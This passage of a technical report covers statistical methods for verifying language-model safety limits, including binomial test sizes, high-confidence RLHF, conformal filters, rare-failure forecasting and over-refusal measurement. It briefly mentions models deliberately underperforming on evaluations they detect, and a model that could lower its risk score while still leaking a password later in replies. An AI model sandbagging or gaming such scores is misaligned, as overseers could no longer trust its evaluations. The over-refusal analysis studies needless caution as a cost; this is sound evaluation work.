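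If the test shows violations, the exact bound (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) is the largest p at which the probability of seeing that many violations or fewer is at least δ. Before testing, the developer can use the binomial formula to calculate how likely a good policy is to pass, as *Available Guardrails* (2026) recommends. The table shows these probabilities for a limit of 0.1% at δ = 5%.

| Violations allowed | Tests needed | Highest measured rate that passes | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% |
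|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 0.021% | 31% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 0.048% | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 0.059% | 77% |
| 100 | 118,000 | 0.085% | over 99% |

A policy with half the tolerated violation rate fails the shortest test almost four times in five. A developer who responded by making the policy more cautious would give up reward unnecessarily, because a longer test would have shown that the policy was already acceptable.

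The developer has to choose a row in advance. Suppose the developer instead runs 3,000 tests, extends the test to 4,700 after one violation, and extends it to 6,300 after a second. A policy with a true rate of exactly 0.1% then has a 9.4% chance of passing at one of the three stages, although each stage on its own has a δ of 5%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses an anytime-valid bound, which holds no matter when the developer stops and requires only modestly more data.

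Published safety benchmarks are often much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how well a clean result on a 520-prompt benchmark distinguishes a harm rate from one half as large. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely distinguishes those two rates.

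Skilled attacks can provide as much evidence as ordinary prompts in far fewer tests. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack is nine times as likely when the model is safe. In Kaur's comparison, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. An attack that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence, so a developer needs to know the attack's success rate on safe models in addition to any published rate on unsafe ones. All such tests assume that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use, but models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect.

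Clean test results also support weaker conclusions when an agent can make many attempts at a harmful task with several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must pass four steps in order. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails every time. At 97.5% confidence, these results are compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every step. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in use than it was in testing, whatever it has learned on the way.

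### Using one test set repeatedly

Testing many policies on the same prompts brings back the selection problem that fresh data should solve. Suppose a developer tests 20 policies, each with a violation rate of 0.1% and a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

The usual correction is to divide δ by the number of policies. With 20 policies, each test uses a δ of 0.25% and requires about 6,000 clean cases instead of 3,000. With 1,000 policies, each test requires about 9,900, because the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

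The correction still works when each policy depends on earlier results, provided that the developer learns only whether each policy passed and stops at the first pass. The developer then builds a third policy only after two failures, so that policy is the same whatever the test prompts are.

The test no longer works if the developer looks at the individual violations. Suppose a policy gives harmful responses to five of 3,000 test prompts and the developer trains it to refuse those five. The policy will now pass, but its behaviour on other prompts may hardly have changed. The test prompts have become training data, and the developer needs new ones.

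### High-confidence RLHF

The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* makes a test on fresh data part of the training procedure. It follows the Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019. A Seldonian algorithm must keep the probability of returning an unsafe solution at or below δ, and it may return "no solution found" when the evidence is too weak. High-confidence RLHF applies this to a limit τ on the mean cost of a language model's responses:

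1. Divide the available prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the policy to maximize reward subject to (mean cost) + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ, using a Lagrange multiplier as in *Safe RLHF*.
3. Generate responses to the m test prompts, score them with the cost model, and calculate the upper bound (mean cost) + t · (standard deviation of cost) / √m. The number t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 10% and a large test set.
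4. Return the policy if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise return "no solution found", in which case the developer might go back to the original model.

The extra term in step 2 makes the policy more likely to pass the test. Without it, the policy's mean cost would probably end up close to τ, and because training evaluates many versions of the policy on the same data, the estimate would also be too optimistic. For batches of B responses, the multiplier is

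K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m

The factors 4 and 2 come from experiment, and each t is calculated for its own sample size. Suppose the standard deviation is 6, B is 64, m is 4,000 and δ is 10%. To pass the test, the measured mean must be at least 0.12 below τ, but the training target is 4.1 below it. Almost all of this training margin comes from the batch size, which does not affect how accurately the test measures the finished policy. Smaller batches would therefore make the policy more cautious without strengthening the guarantee.

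The procedure makes a mistake only if the policy's true mean cost is above τ and the calculated bound is at or below τ. The bound is then below the true mean, which happens with probability at most δ if the average cost on the test set is normally distributed.

This limits how often the procedure returns an unsafe policy, but not what share of the returned policies are unsafe. If δ = 10% and training produced only unsafe policies, up to 10% of them could pass, and every returned policy would be unsafe.

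As with the mean-variance rule, the calculated bound can be too low if severe costs are so rare that the test set contains none. As an alternative, the paper offers Hoeffding's inequality, which does not assume a normal distribution but requires limits on the possible costs.

In the main check of the guarantee, the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times with τ = 0 and δ = 10%, each time on 1,000 resampled prompts. None of the 30 policies was unsafe when scored on a large separate dataset. Even if the runs were fully independent, 30 successes would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. Every policy also passed the test in step 3, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe policy.

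A second experiment compared the method with *Safe RLHF* on Llama3.2-3B, using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. The table shows whether the trained model's mean cost met each threshold.

| Method | τ = 0 | τ = −4 | τ = −7 | τ = −9 | τ = −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| High-confidence RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each entry comes from a single trial. High-confidence RLHF also trained with a safety margin that *Safe RLHF* lacked, so the comparison doesn't show whether *Safe RLHF* with a lower threshold would have done as well.

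The extra caution did not seem to make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the high-confidence model's response more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29.

The guarantee applies only to the mean cost assigned by the cost model, and only if the distribution of prompts stays the same. A mean below zero has no fixed meaning because, unlike the cost model in *Safe RLHF*, this one was trained only on comparisons of which response was more harmful. Adding 5 to every score would fit those comparisons equally well. A developer who wants to limit the violation rate could have people label the test responses and replace the t-test with the binomial bound, keeping the rest of the procedure.

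### Conformal risk control

A Seldonian algorithm can reject an unsafe policy, but it cannot make someone else's finished model safe, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out. Conformal methods can do this by adding a filter to the model and using fresh data to set the filter's strictness.

The basic version, conformal risk control, limits the mean. It requires that loosening the filter never lowers the cost of any case. The developer collects N cases and chooses the loosest setting for which

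(total cost of the N cases + highest possible cost) / (N + 1) ≤ τ

The additional cost is for the next case, which the developer has not seen and so assumes has the maximum cost. If the N + 1 cases are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, the next case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected cost is at most τ. With 999 cases, a maximum cost of 1 and a limit of 1%, the filter can let through a total cost of up to 9.

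*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends this to CVaR. It replaces each cost C with t + max(C − t, 0)/α, where the cut-off t comes from separate data, and then applies the same rule. If α is 5% and t is 0, the highest possible cost becomes 20 instead of 1. With 999 cases, the allowance for the next case then lowers the usable limit by 0.02 instead of 0.001, so strict limits require more data. The guarantee is an average over possible datasets and has no δ, so an unlucky dataset can lead to a filter that is too loose.

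A filter added after training can discard a lot of useful output. To reduce this loss, Yeh and colleagues include the filter in training. They use half of each batch to set the filter and the other half to improve the model's performance under that setting. In tests on tumour images and battery operation, this method gave better average performance than adding the filter after training, while keeping the risk guarantee.

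Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a filter to limit the CVaR of human-rated harm when only a machine score is available in use. They generate several responses to each prompt in a sample and obtain both human ratings and machine scores. For each prompt and each possible cut-off on the machine score, they record the worst human rating among the responses that score below it. At each cut-off, they calculate the CVaR of these worst ratings across the prompts and add a margin for sampling error. They then pick the highest cut-off for which this total stays within the limit both there and at all lower cut-offs. In use, the system generates responses until one scores below the chosen cut-off.

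The method does not require the machine score to be accurate. If the score ranks responses badly, the cut-off has to be lower and the system discards more responses. A cut-off that rejects 90% of responses to every prompt would require ten attempts per answer on average. Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B and a confidence of 95%. The CVaR on separate prompts stayed within the limit for α between 10% and 50%, and better machine scores reduced the number of attempts. However, a toxicity classifier supplied the "human" ratings, and a deliberately biased version of it supplied the machine scores. The guarantee for their preferred version holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if the distribution of prompts does not change.

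A sequel by Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drops the requirement that the distribution stay the same. Its method adjusts the filter after every round, tightening it after severe harm and loosening it otherwise. After T rounds, the CVaR of the harm over those rounds exceeds the limit by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T, even if an adversary chooses the prompts.

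That amount can be large. With α at 15%, a limit of 0.1 and costs between 0 and 1, the constants in the proof still allow an excess of about 0.15 after 10,000 rounds. In simulations with changing toxicity levels, the method kept CVaR close to the limit, which is much better than the proof guarantees. A filter that was set on the first 1,000 samples and then left fixed was far too strict. But the method needs a measure of the true harm of each response soon after the system gives it, which is rarely possible for a chatbot. It also corrects for severe harm only after the harm has occurred.

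### Failures too rare to count

Evaluators cannot practically confirm a limit as strict as one violation in 100 million responses by counting violations. They can instead try to learn about such failures from smaller samples by measuring how close the model comes to failing.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful response, which can differ between two queries even if neither has produced one yet. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%. Equivalently, ln(−ln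 p) falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of queries rises. Extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in large samples, predicts such a line for many distributions. The method fits this line to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the queries.

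The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because the researchers could calculate it without sampling. The forecast also assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, and organized attackers would violate that assumption.

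Forecasting requires good estimates of each query's elicitation probability, which can take many samples to obtain. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | One response, always choosing the likeliest token | 10,000 sampled responses |
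|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid taking 10,000 samples, they use importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful responses more common. They then sample from the unsafe version and correct for the change:

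estimated risk = average of (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version), counting harmless responses as zero

A harmful response with a probability of 1 in a million under the original model and 1 in 100 under the unsafe version gets a weight of 0.0001, the ratio of the two probabilities. The unsafe version should differ as little as possible from the original, because large differences make the weights vary widely. To limit the differences, Angell and colleagues tune the strength of the added vector, mix the two models' probabilities, and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

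The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000, for which 500 direct samples would usually contain no harmful response. It also showed that the models are very sensitive to wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording, but 28% with the worst of 25 paraphrases. Testing only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk.

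The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. The unsafe version must also produce the same kinds of harm as the original. If the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful response, a small sample will probably contain none, and the estimate will be too low. Taking 10,000 direct samples cannot confirm the smallest estimates, because even if none are harmful, they show only that the risk is below about 1 in 3,300.

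Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, raise the further concern that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test. They prefer forecasting but find that it can underestimate risk. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. One possible cause is that the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt, and no method of extrapolating can correct for prompts it has no information about.

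Developers can train a model so that forecasts of its highest risks in later use are more accurate. At each step, they split the prompts at random into a small test set and a large set that represents later use. They forecast the highest risks in the large set from the small one and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

This means training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained a model on a fixed split to protect a password, without guarding against this, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method blocks any part of an update that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk.

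With this safeguard, the squared error in the password task fell by a factor of about 60, and the typical error by a factor of about eight. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. In a grid task with rare traps, the safeguard reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary reward training. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 prompt sets.

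The largest of these models had 8 billion weights. The training also requires a large set of prompts that resembles later use. A model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. In the password task, the score covers only the first token of a reply, so the model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-weight model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. By the rule of three, this supports a leak rate below about 0.04% for the trained version on prompts of the same kind.

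## Telling a useful safety constraint from needless caution

A policy that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, so it passes any test that counts only harmful answers. When a policy meets its safety limit, the developer still has to find out whether the constraint caused this and how much less useful it made the policy. The table lists six checks, most of which need only a few extra training runs or a separate set of prompts.

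| Check | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with a different α | The violation rate on fresh cases moves with α | The rate stays the same |
| Train without the constraint | The policy breaks the limit | The policy meets the limit anyway |
| Tighten an ordinary mean constraint until task performance is equal | The mean constraint leaves a worse tail | The tails are the same |
| Read the cases that dominate the worst-case distribution | They form a group that could grow in use | They are labelling errors or unrelated oddities |
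| Test on a shift that played no part in choosing r | The limit still holds | The limit holds only on the shift used for tuning |
| Send harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones | The policy answers them usefully | The policy refuses or evades |

### Does the constraint change the policy?

If a policy trained without the constraint has violations in 0.3% of cases and the limit is 1%, the constraint has no effect. In Lagrangian training, the multiplier λ shows the same thing by falling to zero when the policy stays below the limit. If λ settles above zero, it also estimates how much more reward a looser limit would allow. When strong duality holds, raising the limit τ slightly increases the best achievable reward by about λ times the change. With λ = 0.2, raising a limit on average cost from 25 to 26 would gain about 0.2 units of reward.

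This check needs cases that weren't used in training, because a large network can memorize its safety examples. Violations on those examples then disappear, the Lagrange multiplier falls, and the constraint stops influencing training even though new prompts still lead to harm.

Changing the settings of an active constraint should also change the policy's behavior. If two policies have true violation rates of 1% and 2%, the developer needs about 2,300 fresh cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The developer also needs more than one training run per setting, because runs with identical settings can differ by more than one percentage point. When Entesari and Fazlyab raised α from 1% to 20%, the harm score hardly changed, so α did not control harm.

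### The price of robustness

*The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) studies plans with many uncertain quantities, each within a known range. Preparing for all of them to take their worst values at once usually makes the objective much worse. The paper's method lets the planner choose a budget Γ, the number of quantities that may take their worst values together. The price of robustness is how much of the objective the planner gives up for this protection.

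Suppose a project has 100 jobs that should take 10 hours each, but any job could take up to 2 hours more or less. Allowing for every delay at once means planning for 1,200 hours. With Γ = 30, the plan allows for 30 full delays, or 1,060 hours. If the delays are independent and as likely to be negative as positive, the chance of needing more time is at most

e^(−Γ²/(2 · 100)) = e^(−4.5), or about 1.1%

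Accepting that risk reduces the safety margin from 20% to 6%. But the bound assumes that delays are independent. If a strike delays every job, the project needs all 1,200 hours. Language model failures are often correlated in the same way, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses.

Extra caution can also stop having any effect. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) proves that in some problems, raising the uncertainty budget Γ past a certain level leaves the best plan unchanged. A developer who tightens a setting and sees no difference should therefore compare the constrained policy with the unconstrained one. If they behave the same way, the constraint was too loose to matter, but if they differ, the constrained policy may already include every available precaution.

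For a trained policy, the price is

1 − (reward with the robust constraint) / (reward with the ordinary constraint)

with both rewards measured under the nominal distribution. The choice of baseline matters. If the reward is 100 with no constraint, 90 with an ordinary one and 72 with a robust one, robustness costs 20%. Comparing 72 with 100 would give 28%, which includes the cost of meeting the safety limit at all.

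The gap between a policy's nominal and worst-case objective values is not a substitute for this measurement. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026) calculates both for local bodies that buy electricity for residents. As the uncertainty budget grew, the worst-case adjustment in the objective first rose, then fell because the plan relied less on market trading. A language model that refuses most requests would also have a small adjustment, because it would do little that could go wrong in the worst case. The adjustment would not count the useful work lost to those refusals.

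### Performance against tail cost

A price of 20% could be a bargain or a waste, depending on how much harm it prevents. To find out, the developer can train each method at several settings and plot the results, with the tail cost on fresh cases along the horizontal axis and task performance on the vertical axis. Better policies lie towards the upper left. These invented results show what to look for:

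| Constraint | Reward | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 25 | 95 | 180 |
| Mean cost at most 10 | 88 | 70 |
| Mean cost at most 5 | 75 | 30 |
| CVaR at most 50 | 85 | 48 |
| CVaR at most 25 | 74 | 29 |

From right to left, the curve for the mean constraint is fairly flat at first. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 lowers tail cost by 110 units and reward by 7. The next step lowers tail cost by only 40 units and reward by 13, so it adds much less safety per unit of reward lost.

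At a reward of 85, the CVaR constraint achieves a CVaR of 48, clearly better than the mean constraint's value of about 61, which is linearly interpolated from the neighbouring points. Near a reward of 75, the two methods perform almost equally, so a developer who wanted a CVaR of about 30 might as well use the simpler mean constraint. Comparing only the first and last rows would suggest that the CVaR constraint was needed to reduce the CVaR from 180 to 29, when a lower limit on the mean reduces it almost as much. Tetteh and Fleming found that this simpler remedy sometimes works for running robots.

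### Refusing harmless requests

A model over-refuses when it declines requests it could have answered safely. A limit on harmful answers does not discourage this. Suppose 300 of 10,000 requests are dangerous and a model gives harmful answers to 200 of those 300. The other three policies below each reduce the violation rate from 2% of all requests to 0.2%.

| Policy | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
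|---|---|---|
| Original model | 200 | 0 |
| Selective | 20 | 97 |
| Crude | 20 | 1,940 |
| Refuses 90% of all requests at random | 20 | 8,730 |

The selective policy refuses about one harmless request for every two harmful answers it prevents, while the crude policy refuses about 11 for every harmful answer it prevents. The policy in the last row is a useful baseline because it requires no training and no ability to recognize harm. A constrained policy that does little better than this baseline has learned to answer less often but has learned little about which requests are dangerous.

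Ordinary prompts are a weak test of over-refusal because few of them come near the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. The test set XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model cannot do well by answering everything.

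A test set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous gives only a rough estimate of how often a model refuses such prompts. If it refuses 25 of them, its true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%. By itself, the rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use. If prompts like these make up 1% of traffic, a model that refuses 40% of them annoys few users, because those refusals add only 0.4 percentage points to its overall refusal rate. The same model could still be useless to a pharmacist or a security engineer, whose normal questions sound dangerous. A search for phrases such as "I can't help" also misses evasive answers, such as advice to consult a professional, which may be no more useful than a refusal.

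A developer can limit over-refusal by adding another chance constraint, for example that the policy may refuse at most 2% of harmless requests. If training cannot meet both this limit and the harm limit, the model does not distinguish harmful from harmless requests well enough. Tightening the harm limit further would then mostly produce more refusals.

### When robust training gives the ordinary classifier

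Some forms of robustness can be shown mathematically to offer no advantage over a simpler constraint. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) analyzed divergence sets, such as the KL set, for classifiers that are either right or wrong on each case. They proved that the classifier with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, unless the worst case has already reached 100%.

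This follows from the KL formula, in which the worst-case error rate for a given r depends only on the ordinary rate and rises with it. At r = 0.01, for example, ordinary rates of 4% and 5% have worst cases of 7.1% and 8.4%. Minimizing one rate therefore also minimizes the other. Likewise, for a limit on harm with yes-or-no labels, a KL set only tightens α, so it cannot produce a better policy than an ordinary constraint with the same stricter α.

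In practice, robust training uses a smooth loss instead of counting errors, but this does not fix the method. Hu and colleagues proved that when robust training settles on a classifier with a single numerical output, ordinary training with some steeper loss could settle on the same classifier. A steeper loss gives more weight to badly misclassified cases, so the classifier becomes more sensitive to outliers and wrong labels.

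Their remedy is to put the cases into groups and allow nature to change only the size of each group. For a χ² set of modest radius r, the worst-case error is then

(average error) + √r · (standard deviation of the error across groups)

Suppose a classifier has error rates of 5% and 25% on two equally large groups. At r = 0.25, its worst-case error is 15% + 0.5 · 10%, or 20%. A classifier with an error rate of 16% on both groups has a higher average error but a lower worst-case error, so robust training can select a different model than minimizing average error would.

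Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers and a KL set, using the classes as groups. The table gives error rates in percent, first on ordinary test data and then under the worst-case change in class proportions.

| Dataset | Ordinary test: standard / KL / grouped KL | Worst class shares: standard / KL / grouped KL |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 15.3 / 15.4 / 18.7 | 30.4 / 30.4 / 19.1 |
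| Letter | 14.3 / 15.2 / 19.3 | 36.6 / 34.7 / 22.5 |
| MNIST (digits) | 10.0 / 11.5 / 12.7 | 14.4 / 15.9 / 13.8 |
| Satimage (land use) | 25.2 / 30.8 / 32.2 | 39.5 / 47.9 / 39.6 |

On the income data, the grouped version lost 3.4 percentage points of ordinary accuracy but gained more than 11 under the worst group shares. On Satimage it lost 7 points with no gain under the worst shares. The evaluation used the same groups and radius as the training, which favours the method, yet it still failed on one of the four datasets.

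### Why large networks need regularization

Training on the loss of the worst group may not be enough for a large neural network. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained networks this way, a method called group DRO. One task was to recognize hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. With standard settings, the networks fitted nearly every training example, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and there was no worst group left to improve. The networks still did badly on new pictures of blond men.

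Stronger regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, changed the results. The table shows accuracy on the worst group with standard settings and with early stopping, which ends training after a few passes over the data.

| Task | Ordinary, standard | Group DRO, standard | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on misleading backgrounds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
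| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Logical relation between sentences | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The gap between the last two columns is large partly because early stopping made ordinary training much worse on the two image tasks. Group DRO still improved on the better of the two ordinary results by 26, 47 and 12 percentage points. The loss in average accuracy depended on the kind of regularization. On the bird task, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.2% with early stopping, but only to 96.6% with a strong penalty on large weights, which gave 84.6% accuracy on the worst group.

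*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats the warning that a network can overfit its minority groups and end up as biased as one from ordinary training. It also notes that group DRO is hard to apply in practice because it needs a group label for every training and validation case.

### Evidence from real shifts

Early results for DRO on real distribution shifts were discouraging. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), an ordinary neural network and one trained with DRO both fell from 98.8% to 92.5% accuracy at predicting sepsis under shift. Several quite different models had identical scores, which may mean that they all mostly predicted the more common outcome. On unemployment, the two networks scored 96.0% and 96.1%. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*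 (2024) described robust methods as ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

More recent comparisons have mixed results. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) found only modest gains over ordinary training in predicting which customers would leave a company and which patients would die. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that DRO without groups sometimes did worse than ordinary training, with accuracy near zero on the worst group. But *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) presents an optimizer that did best on most of 14 tabular datasets. Those datasets had strong shifts, rare classes or extreme values, which are conditions where DRO ought to help.

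*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports the strongest positive result. Kim, Jo and Chae adapted TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions for a table after seeing labelled examples from it. They changed only 8,320 of its weights (0.016%) and estimated the groups by clustering, so they needed no group labels. Across five datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 47.3% when these weights were trained in the ordinary way and 72.6% with group DRO. Since the model, the data and the adjustable weights were the same, the difference comes from the training objective. On the same datasets, five earlier robust methods that also work without group labels averaged between 39% and 63%, and an ordinary small network averaged 45%.

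These tests measured accuracy on groups that were rare in the training data. Kim and colleagues also trained models to predict income in one US state and tested them in another, which is closer to a real change of circumstances. Their second robust method, which this report calls multi-source, builds its ambiguity set from predictions based on different subsets of the data.

| Trained in, tested in | Original TabPFN | Group DRO | Multi-source |
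|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Massachusetts, Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |
| Michigan, Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |

Worst-group accuracy improved in two transfers and fell in the third, where the original model had done best. Robust training seems to have helped most where the original model had a serious weakness. A developer can check the original model for such a weakness before using robust training.

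Protection may also disappear when the actual shift differs from the modelled one. Group DRO allows the size of each group to change but assumes that the cases within each group stay the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested changes within the minority group itself. On the celebrity photographs, a method that had been slightly ahead on the original test lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy. Tuning r on one shift and reporting results only on that shift would hide such a loss, so at least one kind of shift should be excluded from tuning.

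### Could the worst case happen?

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) points out that a divergence ball limits the size of a shift without modelling how it arises. The worst-case shift can therefore put more weight on the cases with the highest losses even if nothing connects them. The developer can calculate the worst-case weights w for the finished policy and read the cases with the largest weights. If these are medical questions in Spanish, a new group of users could easily make them more common, but no plausible event would make a garbled prompt, a wrong label and a riddle all more common at once.

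A simple number shows how concentrated the weights are:

effective number of cases = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

When 10,000 prompts have equal weights, the effective number of prompts is 10,000. If it falls to 12, the constraint is protecting the policy against a distribution concentrated on about a dozen prompts. This can be reasonable, because one new jailbreak really could account for much of an attacker's traffic, but the developer should be able to identify the attack.

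The radius deserves the same scrutiny. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive a bound on the extra loss after a shift, for a Wasserstein set of radius r:

L · (distance from the set to the new distribution) + (a penalty that grows with r) + (terms that do not depend on r)

L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with distance. If L is 10 and the new distribution lies 0.03 from the old one, the first term is 0.3 with no robustness (r = 0), 0.1 at r = 0.02, and zero at r = 0.03. Increasing r beyond that only adds to the penalty. Most earlier guarantees required r to shrink to zero as data accumulated. Li and colleagues regard such guarantees as protection against overfitting rather than against a substantial shift.

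They also find that DRO does better than a rival method, robust satisficing, when the developer knows the size of a shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing sets an acceptable level of loss and then minimizes how quickly the loss can rise above that level as the distribution shifts. It can do better than DRO if the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated. A developer who expects more jailbreak attempts knows something about the direction, but a DRO ball that treats all directions alike does not use that knowledge.

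### How much caution is justified?

The most rigorous defence of DRO concerns sampling error. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, consider a planner who uses N independent observations to predict the average cost of a decision. The planner is disappointed if the true average exceeds the prediction. If the prediction is the sample average, this happens about half the time, however large N is. They require the probability of disappointment to shrink at least as fast as e^(−rN), whatever the true distribution. They prove that the least pessimistic method that achieves this predicts the highest average cost over the likelihood set, KL(P̂, P) ≤ r.

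The proof depends on how often misleading data appear. If the true distribution is P, the probability of drawing data that look like P̂ is roughly e^(−N · KL(P̂, P)). Suppose a rival method, given P̂, predicted a cost below the worst mean in the set. Then some distribution P with a divergence below r would have a true cost above the prediction. That P would produce data like P̂ with a probability larger than e^(−rN), so the rival method would underestimate the true cost too often.

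This requires modest pessimism. For small r, the pessimism adds about √(2r) standard deviations to the sample mean. With a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 6 and r = 0.01, the prediction is about 10.85.

The theorem gives good grounds for a margin of this kind, but it does not support choosing a large radius to protect against changes in the distribution. It assumes that the observations come from the same distribution as the cases met in use, and that the decision does not affect that distribution. The parameter r is the rate at which the risk of disappointment falls as data accumulate, not the size of any shift. The theorem's optimality result also concerns predictions. A planner who would accept more frequent disappointment in return for lower costs has no reason to require that the risk fall at rate r.

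The bound for a finite sample is (N + 1)^d e^(−rN), where N is the number of observations, d is the number of possible scenarios, and r is the exponential decay rate. More scenarios therefore require more observations. For a finished policy whose answers are either harmful or not, d is 2, and at r = 0.01 the bound falls below 5% after about 1,800 observations. With 1,000 scenarios and the same r, it takes about 1.4 million.

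Kuhn and colleagues defend the worst-case criterion by citing research in psychology and neuroscience that indicates many decision-makers have little tolerance for unknown probabilities. This helps explain why planners find the criterion attractive, but it is weak evidence that using it reduces harm.

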